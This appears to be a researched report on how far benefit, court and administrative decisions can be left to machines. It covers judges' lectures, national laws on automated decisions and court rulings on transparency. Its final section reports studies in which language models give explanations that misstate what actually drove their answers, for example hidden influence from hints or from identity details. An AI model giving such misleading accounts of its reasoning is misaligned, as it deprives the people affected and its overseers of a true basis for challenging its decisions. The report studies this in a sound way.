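# Which decisions can be left to machines: a graded account from benefit calculations to decisions that call for human empathy

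## The idea of a spectrum of decisions

The decisions that pension offices, courts and hospitals make about people range widely in how much judgment they require. An official calculates a pension from a record of contributions and a table of rates, and any careful official with the same record should reach the same figure. Judges can disagree, however carefully they work, about whether doctors should switch off a life-support machine, because they may have to weigh the medical evidence against what the patient believed and what the family remembers. Computers have done pension arithmetic for decades. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, software could also draft legal advice and whole judgments, so the people who run courts and public services now have to decide how much of this range to leave to machines.

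Sir Geoffrey Vos set out the range of decisions in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, a lecture he gave at Pembroke College, Oxford, in November 2024. He was then Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice and second most senior judge in England and Wales. He returned to the subject in several later lectures and changed his mind on parts of it.

### The spectrum as Vos first drew it

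Vos put "broadly mechanical" decisions at the left-hand end of the spectrum: calculating pensions, benefits, personal injury damages and loss of earnings. He thought people were, or would become, fairly relaxed about machines making these decisions, because the algorithms would be fairly transparent. A right of appeal to a human judge would probably make people more confident.

More complex advice and decisions fall in the middle of the spectrum. He worried about the time needed to check these, because an AI might write a judgment in minutes that would take a human judge days or weeks to check.

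The far end holds the cases he called "peculiarly human", such as whether to remove a child from its parents, whether to switch off a life-support machine, whether to treat a murder less seriously because provocation caused severe emotional distress, and how to sentence when the defence relies on emotional mitigation (mitigation means facts about the offender or the offence that are offered as reasons for a lighter sentence). He said most people would find it inconceivable for society to let a machine make such decisions, or perhaps even assist with them. They depend on human empathy, which machines lack.

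Three factors, in his account, should determine where on this line AI may advise or decide:

- Human confidence in the technology. People already live with algorithms that work out their taxes and benefits, partly because they believe they could take a complaint to an independent court. He doubted that they had the same confidence in machines where a decision turns on empathy.
- The higher cost of using humans, which he expected to push even reluctant judges and lawyers towards accepting what a machine advises.
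- Ethics, or fundamental human rights. Most people would want humans to choose which decisions machines take, and he doubted that anyone would want machines to take all of them.

Of these three factors, confidence and cost mostly predict what people will tolerate and what tight budgets will make necessary, while the third gives a reason why a decision ought to stay with a person. Cost also has some moral weight, since a claimant benefits from getting compensation this week instead of in two years. But low cost and a lack of objections aren't enough to justify a particular delegation.

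Vos himself found it hard to say when a decision involves empathy, and whether empathy is the only thing people want to protect. An injured pedestrian, for example, may be distressed by a damages figure calculated from a formula. He suggested a right to "material human consideration" of decisions that need empathy or emotional intelligence, but acknowledged that someone would have to say which decisions those are. He also expected AI to become at least as reliable as humans, even at tasks that involve some empathy. If he is right, machines' mistakes will not be a lasting reason to keep humans involved in the decisions that most require empathy.

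### How he revised it

Six months later, at Durham University, Vos (2025) withdrew part of the claim. He recalled a debate at his school in which most people thought drivers would never accept speed cameras, but drivers did. He said his Oxford statement about peculiarly human decisions had been "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some people, though certainly not all, might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life.

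That concession means we can't assume everyone agrees about the right-hand end of the spectrum. If people disagree, somebody has to either choose one rule for all of them or let each person choose.

In the same speech Vos also sorted decisions by what a person can do if the decision is wrong. Someone unhappy with an administrative decision, such as a benefit award, can challenge it in court. Someone unhappy with a machine's legal advice can ask a human lawyer, and the advice alone changes nobody's rights. A final judicial decision is, in his phrase, "the end of the road". This second method separates some decisions that the first grouped together. Pensions and injury damages were both at the mechanical end in 2024, but a government department sets a pension and a court awards damages. He recognised that this creates a difficulty for his own position, because a machine's first decision is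 not the end of the road either if people can still appeal to a human judge, and many will ask why machines should not take the routine cases.

Vos repeatedly used injury damages as his test case. In *What a difference a year makes* (Vos, 2025), a talk to a legal technology conference that October, he said that nobody could really tell him why an AI should not assess them from the published authorities, in a couple of minutes instead of perhaps two years. He then gave three reasons to hesitate about machine judges in general: judicial decisions are everyone's last resort; machines will arguably never reproduce human emotion, idiosyncrasy and insight to a satisfactory standard; and a machine's judgment reflects the state of intelligence at one moment, so the law might stop developing with human thought. He also asked whether a convicted criminal should be able to choose to be sentenced by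 a machine, and left the question open.

Vos's position changed most on consent. In Oxford he had argued that requiring people to agree to automated decisions would serve no practical purpose, because organisations would collect the agreement as routinely as they do for website cookies. By April 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) was telling an Edinburgh audience that citizens and businesses should have to give up a human judicial decision only with fully informed consent, and only after legislation that followed a careful debate. In Sydney on 18 August, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) made the refusal of machine-made judicial decisions without consent one of three "essential realities", and said that consent should be freely given as well as fully informed.

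Those qualifications are presumably meant to answer the cookie objection, but it isn't clear that they do. In Edinburgh Vos also predicted that parties would at first have to agree before a machine decided their case, and that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic" once they saw how much quicker and cheaper it was. That sounds much like the way people accept cookies. Requiring agreement also suits some disputes, such as one between two building firms, much better than others, such as care proceedings, where the baby can't agree.

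The Judiciary of England and Wales, in *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026), said he would retire on 31 October 2026. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, has succeeded him, and Scottish Legal News used his new title in *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*, which announced his 20 November lecture on AI and legal reasoning. So far Birss has supported a narrower role for AI than his predecessor did. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that he wants AI to support judicial decisions, not replace them. His October position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The pilots behind it covered tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies, which are far from deciding who wins a case. Lord Reed, the president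 of the UK Supreme Court, has warned that decisions made by AI could undermine public trust, according to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026).

### An older dispute

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a harder position in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. It troubled him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw a future for automated therapy. He granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some of their answers might even be correct. But he argued that they ought not to make these decisions, because they would reach them on grounds that no person should be willing to accept.

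John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, disagreed with Weizenbaum. According to Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". In "An Unreasonable Book", his review published the same year, McCarthy wrote that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was up to it. He also complained that fierce, vague moralising invites abuse by those in authority.

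McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagree over whether good results are enough to justify leaving a decision to a machine. McCarthy thinks they are, so any ban would last only until machines improved. Weizenbaum thinks a person is owed a decision from someone who can understand what it means to them. Vos has made both kinds of objection. In Oxford he said that machines could not easily learn to replicate empathy "at the moment at least", which allows for the possibility that they will improve. In Durham he said, without that qualification, that machines cannot actually have human emotions or show mercy. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, is nearer to Weizenbaum. *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, in Scottish Legal News, reported his view that AI can help to manage and summarise large volumes of material but should never displace the human role of judging.

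### Three kinds of system

Weizenbaum's "computer" and Vos's "machine" each cover more than one technology. At least three kinds of system are now used in decisions about people, and they go wrong in different ways.

The simplest system is a fixed program. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025) defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for tasks such as calculations, and a fixed program is an algorithm in that sense. People write the instructions and the computer carries them out the same way every time. Suppose a pension pays £200 a week after 40 years of contributions and proportionately less for fewer. Someone with 30 years gets 200 × 30/40 = £150. If the figure is wrong, either the contribution record is wrong or the programmer misread the law, and an outsider with the formula can work out which.

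A risk score is an estimate, based on past cases, of how likely a future event is for a particular person. Designers choose the event and the facts to consider, and a statistical procedure then weights each fact to best fit thousands of past cases. One common method adds the weighted facts to get a total, z, and turns it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). For example, a score for reconviction within two years might start z at −2, add 0.3 for each previous conviction and add 0.5 for anyone under 25. A 22-year-old with four convictions would have z = −2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.3, or a probability of about 43%. A 40-year-old with the same record would have z = −0.8, or about 31%.

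No legislature chose those weights. If the score is accurate, roughly 43 in every 100 people like the 22-year-old will have a new conviction within two years, but nobody can tell from the score whether this person will, or what a court should do about a 43% chance. Someone has to choose the threshold at which the consequences change, and that is a policy choice even when the threshold is stored as a software setting.

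A language model is an AI system that learns from enormous quantities of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers then train it further towards answers that people or automated tests rate highly. It writes an answer one piece at a time. Unlike the other two systems, it can read a witness statement and draft a judgment. It usually chooses words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. The reasons it gives are also generated text, and they may not match the computation that produced the result. Vos told his Durham audience that experiments had already shown machines giving equally compelling reasons for opposite outcomes in a range of cases.

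This exposes a gap in the 2024 spectrum. Vos expected people to be relaxed about decisions at the mechanical end because the algorithms there would be transparent. The pension formula is transparent, but an AI that assesses injury damages by reading the authorities is likely to be at least partly a language model, whose workings are far harder to inspect. Anyone judging a delegation therefore has to consider both how mechanical the decision is and how transparent the machine is.

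### Five degrees of delegation

Whether a machine should "decide" something is too coarse a question, because people and machines can share the work in several ways. Five steps cover most of them.

1. Human alone. A person reads the material and decides, with no machine output about the case.
2. Machine informs. The system supplies a chronology, a summary or a risk score, and leaves the outcome open.
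3. Machine recommends and human decides. The system names an outcome or drafts the decision, and a person adopts, changes or rejects it. Vos described one example from the American Arbitration Association, whose AI arbitrator evaluates small construction claims on the documents and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review.
4. Machine decides with appeal to a human. The decision takes effect by itself, and anyone who disputes it can have a person look at the case afresh. His suggestion for injury damages belongs here.
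5. Machine decides with no routine human appeal. A lawsuit may still be possible in theory, but there is no ordinary route to a person.

The second and third steps produce machine-assisted decisions, which a human formally makes after a machine has supplied information, a score, a recommendation or a draft. The fourth and fifth produce automated decisions, which take effect without a human considering the individual case. Real systems can be hard to place on this spectrum. According to Vos, eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, and 90% of them end without human intervention. Whether that is the fourth step or the fifth depends on how easily an unhappy buyer can reach a person. Similarly, a risk score counts as information when it is a bare number, but becomes a recommendation once an agency attaches "refuse" to every score above seven.

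Vos found the line between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions the hardest to draw. A judge under time pressure might approve 1,000 recommendations without considering the individual cases. Under the definitions above, those would be 1,000 automated decisions, even though the judge signed the order.

Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, has proposed a similar grading for the parts of a judge's task. In an October 2026 speech, summarised in the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he found the case for AI most compelling in gathering information, more qualified in analysing the material or proposing outcomes, and most limited in formulating the judge's reasons. The third step above combines a proposed outcome with a draft judgment, but Menon would trust AI less with the draft.

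How far up the scale a given decision can safely go depends on five questions.

1. How much of the decision is rule, meaning a legal test whose outcome follows once the facts are fixed, and how much needs judgment?
2. Can the person affected learn the reasons, dispute them and get a wrong decision changed?
3. What does the decision cost to make, what do its errors cost, and does anyone really check the machine?
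4. What do the law and human rights require, and how much of that can the person's consent alter?
5. What does empathy add to the decision, and might some people be better off without it?

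## Separating rules from judgment within a decision

Deciding a benefit claim involves several smaller decisions, some of which need far more judgment than others. An official finds the facts, works out which legal test governs them, applies it, uses any discretion the law gives, and decides how much the office will pay or reclaim. Rating the whole claim as more or less suitable for a machine can hide the part that needs a person.

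### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a country pays people aged 66 or over a weekly supplement of £220 if they are single and £170 each if they are in a couple. Ruth, who is 68, claimed as a single person, and the office has paid her £220 a week for 30 weeks. Then a neighbour reports that a man called Paul lives with her. Ruth replies that Paul is an old friend whose flat flooded, that he has his own room, and that he gives her £60 a week towards the bills. They also share a car insurance policy and went to Portugal together in May.

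The office can find some of the facts, such as Ruth's date of birth, in a register. No register shows where Paul sleeps or why he stayed on once his flat was dry, so somebody has to decide whether to believe Ruth or the neighbour.

The official must also choose the right test. If Paul is a lodger, his £60 may count as Ruth's income. If he is a guest, nothing changes, and if he is her partner, the couple rate applies.

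The tests for age and rate are simple to apply because both are rules. "Living together as a couple" is a standard, meaning a legal test that requires judgment in each case. British officials decide a very similar question using a list of signposts that the High Court endorsed in *Crake v Supplementary Benefits Commission* (1982). They consider whether the two people share a household, how stable the arrangement is, how they handle money, whether they have a sexual relationship or children, and how they present themselves to others. The signposts have no fixed weights, so two careful officials could read Ruth's file and disagree.

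Suppose the official finds that they have been a couple from the start. The office has overpaid Ruth by £50 a week for 30 weeks, or £1,500, and under the law it "may" recover all or part of this. The office therefore has discretion, which is the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. Reclaiming £1,500, £500 or nothing could each be lawful, depending on how the official weighs Ruth's honesty, health and savings. The question of whether Ruth is part of a couple, by contrast, has a right answer in principle, and a tribunal can correct a wrong one.

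The remedy is arithmetic once someone has chosen the figures. At £10 a week, Ruth would take 150 weeks to repay £1,500.

A computer can handle Ruth's age, the rate and the repayment schedule. But the £1,500 is correct only if Paul is her partner, so the amount can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, if the decision about whether they are a couple is wrong.

### Why lawmakers don't turn everything into rules

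In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, distinguished rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. Under a rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone drives, whereas under a standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, a court decides afterwards for a particular driver. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and leave people to guess in advance how an official or judge will view their conduct.

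Whether a rule is worth writing depends heavily on how often it will be used. If a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and each case costs s to decide under the standard and r under the rule, the rule becomes cheaper once there are more than F/(s − r) cases. Suppose a couple rule would cost £2 million to research and draft, and would cut the cost of a decision from £105 to £5. It would recover that cost after 20,000 claims. If the rule also causes extra mistakes that cost claimants an average of £60 per claim, the real saving is £40 per claim and the break-even point rises to 50,000. A national benefit office can easily exceed either number of claims, which is why benefits law contains so many rules.

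Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules must be crude. A rule that treats everyone who shares an address for six months as a couple would wrongly include flatmates and miss partners who keep two homes. A rule with forty conditions could be much more accurate, but someone has to foresee them all. Domestic arrangements vary so much that legislators have mostly let whoever handles the case decide who counts as a couple.

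### How automation moves the choice

A conventional program can't apply the standard "living together as a couple" as it stands, so its designers have to replace it with a rule that a computer can check and that the legislature didn't write. The program might check for a shared address lasting 26 weeks, a joint bank account and a shared insurance policy, and treat any two as proof of a couple. Ruth and Paul have the address and the insurance, so the program cuts Ruth's benefit. If the designers had required all three, she would have kept the single rate.

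Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as their examples. Officials had once handled applications themselves, with some room to interpret the law. Later they worked through screens that guided and limited them. Eventually the system decided almost all the cases, and the remaining staff mostly built it, managed it or answered questions from the public. The caseworkers' latitude had passed to the lawyers and programmers who translated legislation into code. (Bovens and Zouridis call all such latitude "discretion", a wider use of the word than the legal freedom over Ruth's repayment.)

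They recognised that applicants benefited from no longer depending on the mood or prejudices of an individual official. But they worried that designers were making choices close to lawmaking without the controls that apply to lawmakers, and that a rigid system would treat unusual cases badly. Publishing the decision rules and keeping hardship clauses would help with both problems. In Ruth's case, publication would at least let her lawyer argue that two indicators out of three do not prove a relationship.

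### Laws that try to draw the line

The best-known legal test is Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017. According to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". This margin is room for evaluation that the courts leave largely to the authority, as they often do with exam marks.

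Automating a decision requires a legal provision, so the legislature chooses which decisions to automate, and it has chosen few so far. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, gives broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the practical examples. The broadcasting provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), repeats the ban on automating discretion. If an authority ignores that ban, its decision may be void.

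The German test doesn't quite separate rules from standards, though. Many vague legal terms, such as "prevailing public interest", leave the authority no discretion, because a court can review the answer in full. Read literally, section 35a would let a machine apply them. Some scholars want to exclude these terms because algorithms can't handle them, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found no support for that reading in the legislative history. They also describe a borderline case in which an authority adopts internal guidelines that limit its own discretion and then automates what is left. The authority could then remove the judgment from a decision first and declare it suitable for a machine afterward.

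Ruth's claim would come under a separate German provision for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Authorities must also consider relevant facts that a claimant supplies and the automatic process would miss, such as the flood in Paul's flat. Guckelberger (2024) points out in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that the administration itself decides whether to automate under this provision.

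Most German states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria dropped its restrictions in 2022. Bavarian authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly and offer people non-digital advice and hearings. The rest of the country may follow. Bund und Länder's *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* commits the federal government and the states to revising their procedure laws by the end of 2027 to make AI easier to use. Federal law would then allow automation unless a statute forbids it. The federal government was aiming to put a bill amending the Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026), and that bill could include the change.

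Finland's law, which took effect on 1 May 2023, deals more directly with a mixed claim like Ruth's. Hirvonen (2023) described the bill behind it as limited to rule-based, fully automated decisions. Varma, a pension insurer, issues old-age pension decisions this way. According to its page *Automated decision-making*, a decision can be automated if the matter needs no case-specific consideration, or if the person handling it has already assessed the points that do. An official could therefore decide whether Ruth and Paul are a couple, record the answer, and leave the system to calculate and issue the award.

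Finnish authorities have added their own limits. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, uses no learning AI in its automated decisions. Oikeusrekisterikeskus' *Automated decision-making* explains that the Legal Register Centre makes a separate decision, with reasons, for each type of matter it automates. Anyone who receives an automated refusal from the Centre can ask for a review. Finnish Customs can automate its response to a review request if the customer gets what they asked for, but an official must issue any adverse response. PRH, the patent and registration office, doesn't count a decision as automated if the system drafts it and an officer verifies and finalises it. In this report's terms, this is a machine-assisted decision, provided the officer really considers the case.

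In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. It concluded that systems that make decisions would generally suit only decisions with non-discretionary elements, and that they should not automate discretion. Australia's main benefits statute, the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, doesn't contain this principle. Section 6A allows the head of the department, the Secretary, to use computer programs for any decision under social security law, and treats the program's decision as the Secretary's own. This includes deciding whether two people are a couple, which requires the Secretary to form an opinion from all the circumstances of the relationship. A program's decision has the same legal effect even though the program forms no opinion.

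In 2023, a royal commission into an unlawful automated debt scheme called for a consistent legal framework, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one the following year. Parliament has since enacted a narrower measure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Ruth will be able to learn that a program was involved, but the measure won't require a person to decide whether she is part of a couple.

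Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued to federal departments in 2019, bases its requirements on the harm a decision could do. A department answers a long questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I for brief, reversible effects to Level IV for irreversible ones. The boundaries are at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum score. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for risk-reduction measures takes 15% off its raw score. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

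### What each test would mean for Ruth

| Test | Her age and rate | Whether she and Paul are a couple | How much to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a read literally | Machine, if a specific law permits | Possibly a machine | Official |
| Germany, social benefits provision | Machine | Official, because the facts are in dispute | Probably an official |
| Finland | Machine | Official | Official |
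| Australia, 2004 principle | Machine | Probably an official | Official |
| Australia, section 6A | Machine | Machine permitted | Machine permitted |
| Canada, Level I or II | Machine | Machine permitted | Machine permitted |
| Canada, Level III or IV | Official makes the final decision | Official makes the final decision | Official makes the final decision |

Unlike the other rows, the Canadian rows don't divide the claim into parts. If the department scores its system at Level II because it can restore lost benefit later, the software may decide who counts as a couple. At Level III, an official must make the final decision even if the only question is Ruth's age.

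A department would do better to use both tests, first separating out the parts of a decision that need judgment and then asking how badly a mistake in any part could hurt the claimant. If it considered only judgment, a machine could stop someone's only income without human involvement, as long as a clear rule required it. Considering only harm would let designers rewrite a standard whenever the individual sums were small, even though small sums across a million claims amount to a national policy.

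Under an arrangement like the Finnish customs one, a system could accept Ruth's account and leave her benefit unchanged, but only an official could reject it. This protects claimants well, but the office would have to either tolerate some undeserved payments or select suspicious files for checking, and the selection method would need scrutiny too.

In England and Wales, Ruth would have no general test to rely on. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) records that no specific framework governs automated decisions by the state, and that it is still an open question even whether a public body may lawfully use such a system for a particular statutory function. The Commission plans a project on these decisions, which will begin by identifying the important systems in government and the legal barriers they face.

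### If a language model can apply the standard

It has become harder for lawmakers to defend these tests by saying that software cannot evaluate anything. A language model can read Ruth's letter, the neighbour's report and the insurance policy, go through the signposts and write a page of plausible reasons. Researchers have begun to compare such models with judges. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that legislatures would be able to state a broad goal and have machines turn it into a precise instruction for each situation, so that the law would fit each case as a standard does and still be as certain as a rule.

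So we can no longer reliably use the difference between rules and standards to judge what machines can do, but we can still use it to find where someone has to make a choice and answer for it.

Ruth's repayment is the easier example. Several outcomes are lawful, so a model can't be accurate or inaccurate about which one to choose. It can only predict what officials would do, based on their past decisions, or follow a policy someone has given it. However good the model becomes, a person still has to decide how forgiving the office should be.

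The couple question is harder, because a better model might get it right more often than a tired official would. But the signposts have no official weights, and a model that applies them must in effect weight them. The department could investigate by running Ruth's file many times, changing one fact each time. If removing the trip to Portugal usually changed the answer, the department would have discovered a policy on shared holidays that nobody had adopted. That policy would apply even if nobody ran the test, but once the department knew about it, a senior official could approve it or change the system's instructions, and defend that choice to a tribunal or to Parliament.

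Human caseworkers have unexamined habits too, and some would also give the holiday too much weight, so human judgment is not transparent by nature. But a model's habit could affect every claimant in the country, while a caseworker's habit affects one caseload and a colleague may well disagree with it.

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals on federal benefits, is stricter. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2026) of the tribunal told Canadian judges in June that its non-judicial members may not use generative AI for guidance on an outcome or to write any part of their reasons. One ground he gave was that the technology is unreliable, an objection that better models will weaken. He also argued from the oath of office, and that argument doesn't depend on the quality of the technology. Members swear to do right to all people according to law, and he thinks sharing the decision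 with an AI application would be inconsistent with that oath.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off most of the interest on his debt. The tax office later said it had made no such decision. Two of the three appeal judges agreed, because a decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion and no official had gone through one. The taxpayer therefore could not rely on the letter.

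## Whether the person affected can see and challenge the reasons

Suppose the office's program treats Ruth and Paul as a couple and cuts her benefit. She can appeal, but she will struggle if all she can say is that the decision is wrong. If she knows that the program relied on the shared address and the car insurance, she can send in the repair bill for Paul's flat and explain the insurance. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute them and get the decision changed if it is wrong. For Ruth, it depends on what the office tells her, and an office can be "transparent" in several different ways.

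### Four kinds of transparency

At a minimum, the office could tell Ruth that it used a machine. It could publish the machine's general rules, such as "any two indicators out of three make a couple". It could show her the data it holds about her, which might reveal that the register still lists Paul at her address months after he left. And it could tell her why her case came out as it did. An office can provide any one of these without the others, so Ruth might receive a complete copy of her data and still not know how the program used it.

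Any organisation can disclose that it uses a machine, whatever the technology, but people can't rely on being told. In Britain a legal charity, the Public Law Project, keeps a register of algorithmic tools in public administration and had recorded 55 by 2025. The charity is now studying whether existing routes, such as freedom of information requests and the government's own recording standard, give people enough information to bring a case.

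The technology makes more difference to the other three kinds.

| | Fixed program | Risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | All of them, as a formula or list of steps | The facts considered, their weights and the threshold, though only roughly if the score is complicated | Its instructions and test results, but no readable list of rules |
| Data about the person | Every input | Every input, including data bought from other firms | The documents it received, but not how its training affects its reading of them |
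| Why this case came out as it did | Each step of the calculation | How far each fact raised or lowered the score | Written reasons, which may not match the computation |

France once used a fixed program to allocate university places. According to *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the program ranked applicants for non-selective courses by their school district, then by the order in which they had listed their choices, then by family situation, and broke ties with a random number. A rejected applicant could in principle learn exactly why, even if the reason was an unlucky draw. She could then dispute her recorded address or object to the use of a lottery to allocate places.

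### What courts have required

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law passed by Parliament that allowed public authorities to make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The law's opponents argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess each person's situation, and that if a system could rewrite its own rules, nobody would know which rules it had applied.

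The Council upheld the law because the authority has to set the rules and criteria in advance and the law includes safeguards. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. An official who hears an administrative appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone. The system can't use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. If the authority can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't let the algorithm decide alone.

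The Council also required the authority to control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in plain terms, how it handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision. A language model that stays the same between updates might not fall under that ban, but the authority would still have to explain in detail how the model reached its answer, which would probably be much harder.

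The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI had a smaller role in decisions, but a court still stopped it. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how the government linked 17 categories of records, including people's work, taxes, housing and benefits. A risk model gave points for each suspicious sign, with more points for less probable ones, and anyone who scored above a cut-off could be named in a "risk report". In one of the few published examples, which resembles Ruth's case, two people claim benefits from separate registered addresses but live together. A risk report could stay on file for two years. It marked the person as worth investigating but could not be the only basis for a penalty, so in the terms used here the machine only informed the decision.

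The government kept SyRI's model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret, because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It didn't have to tell people that a report about them existed, although they could ask to see the register. It told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but gave them no way to check this.

The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because nobody could adequately see or verify what the system did. The court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, but found it hard to understand how someone could defend themselves against a risk report. It was also concerned about hidden bias, since the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem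 areas. Staff checked the results for false alarms, but the court found this insufficient because the final selection was also secret. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

The court didn't require the government to publish the whole model, and it left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for some secrecy. One such safeguard could be showing the model to a judge or regulator rather than the public, an approach the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later took to commercial secrets.

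In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. When she asked how the firm had reached that rating, it said it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert said that to check the firm's account, she needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of other scores calculated in the same way.

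The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow them. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that had lost her the contract.

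Even if the firm claimed a trade secret, it had to give the material to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much CK could see. EU law also overrode an Austrian rule that generally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret. A French public authority in the same position would have to stop letting the algorithm decide alone, but a private firm may keep its system if a judge agrees that the secret deserves protection.

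CK had received a plausible explanation that didn't fit the decision. The judgment should help the next person who receives such an explanation, provided that somebody with access to the system checks that it is true. Her dispute over a phone contract was also slow to resolve, with the judgment coming more than five years after she had won in Austria.

### When a language model writes the reasons

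A language model can write a far better letter explaining a decision than a formula can, but the reasons it gives are generated text, not a record of the billions of calculations behind the decision. Training can't easily make the reasons match those calculations, because a rater who can't see the calculations can't reward an explanation for matching them. Many newer models write out some working before they answer. This working does influence the result, but details in the file that the model leaves out of its working may influence it too.

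In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether models' explanations are "faithful", meaning that they reflect what really produced the answer. Twelve publicly downloadable models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as the user's own suggestion, making 41,832 runs in total. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model acknowledged it. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A claimant would normally receive only the final answer, so an agency that deletes the working discards better evidence of the reasons than it sends to the claimant.

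These were exam questions rather than benefit claims. The percentages also depend on how the answers are classified, as three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more encouraging result by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other models acted as predictors. They saw a model's answer to the first case, with or without its explanation, and guessed its answer to the second. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

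gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings.

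But depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

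Sex clearly mattered in that dilemma, but Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations did not generally hide prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changing their sex or race. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives a more worrying example. GPT-4o never mentioned identity in its explanations for one question, yet it picked one of the people described 8% of the time when the question included details of their identity and 95% of the time when the researchers removed those details.

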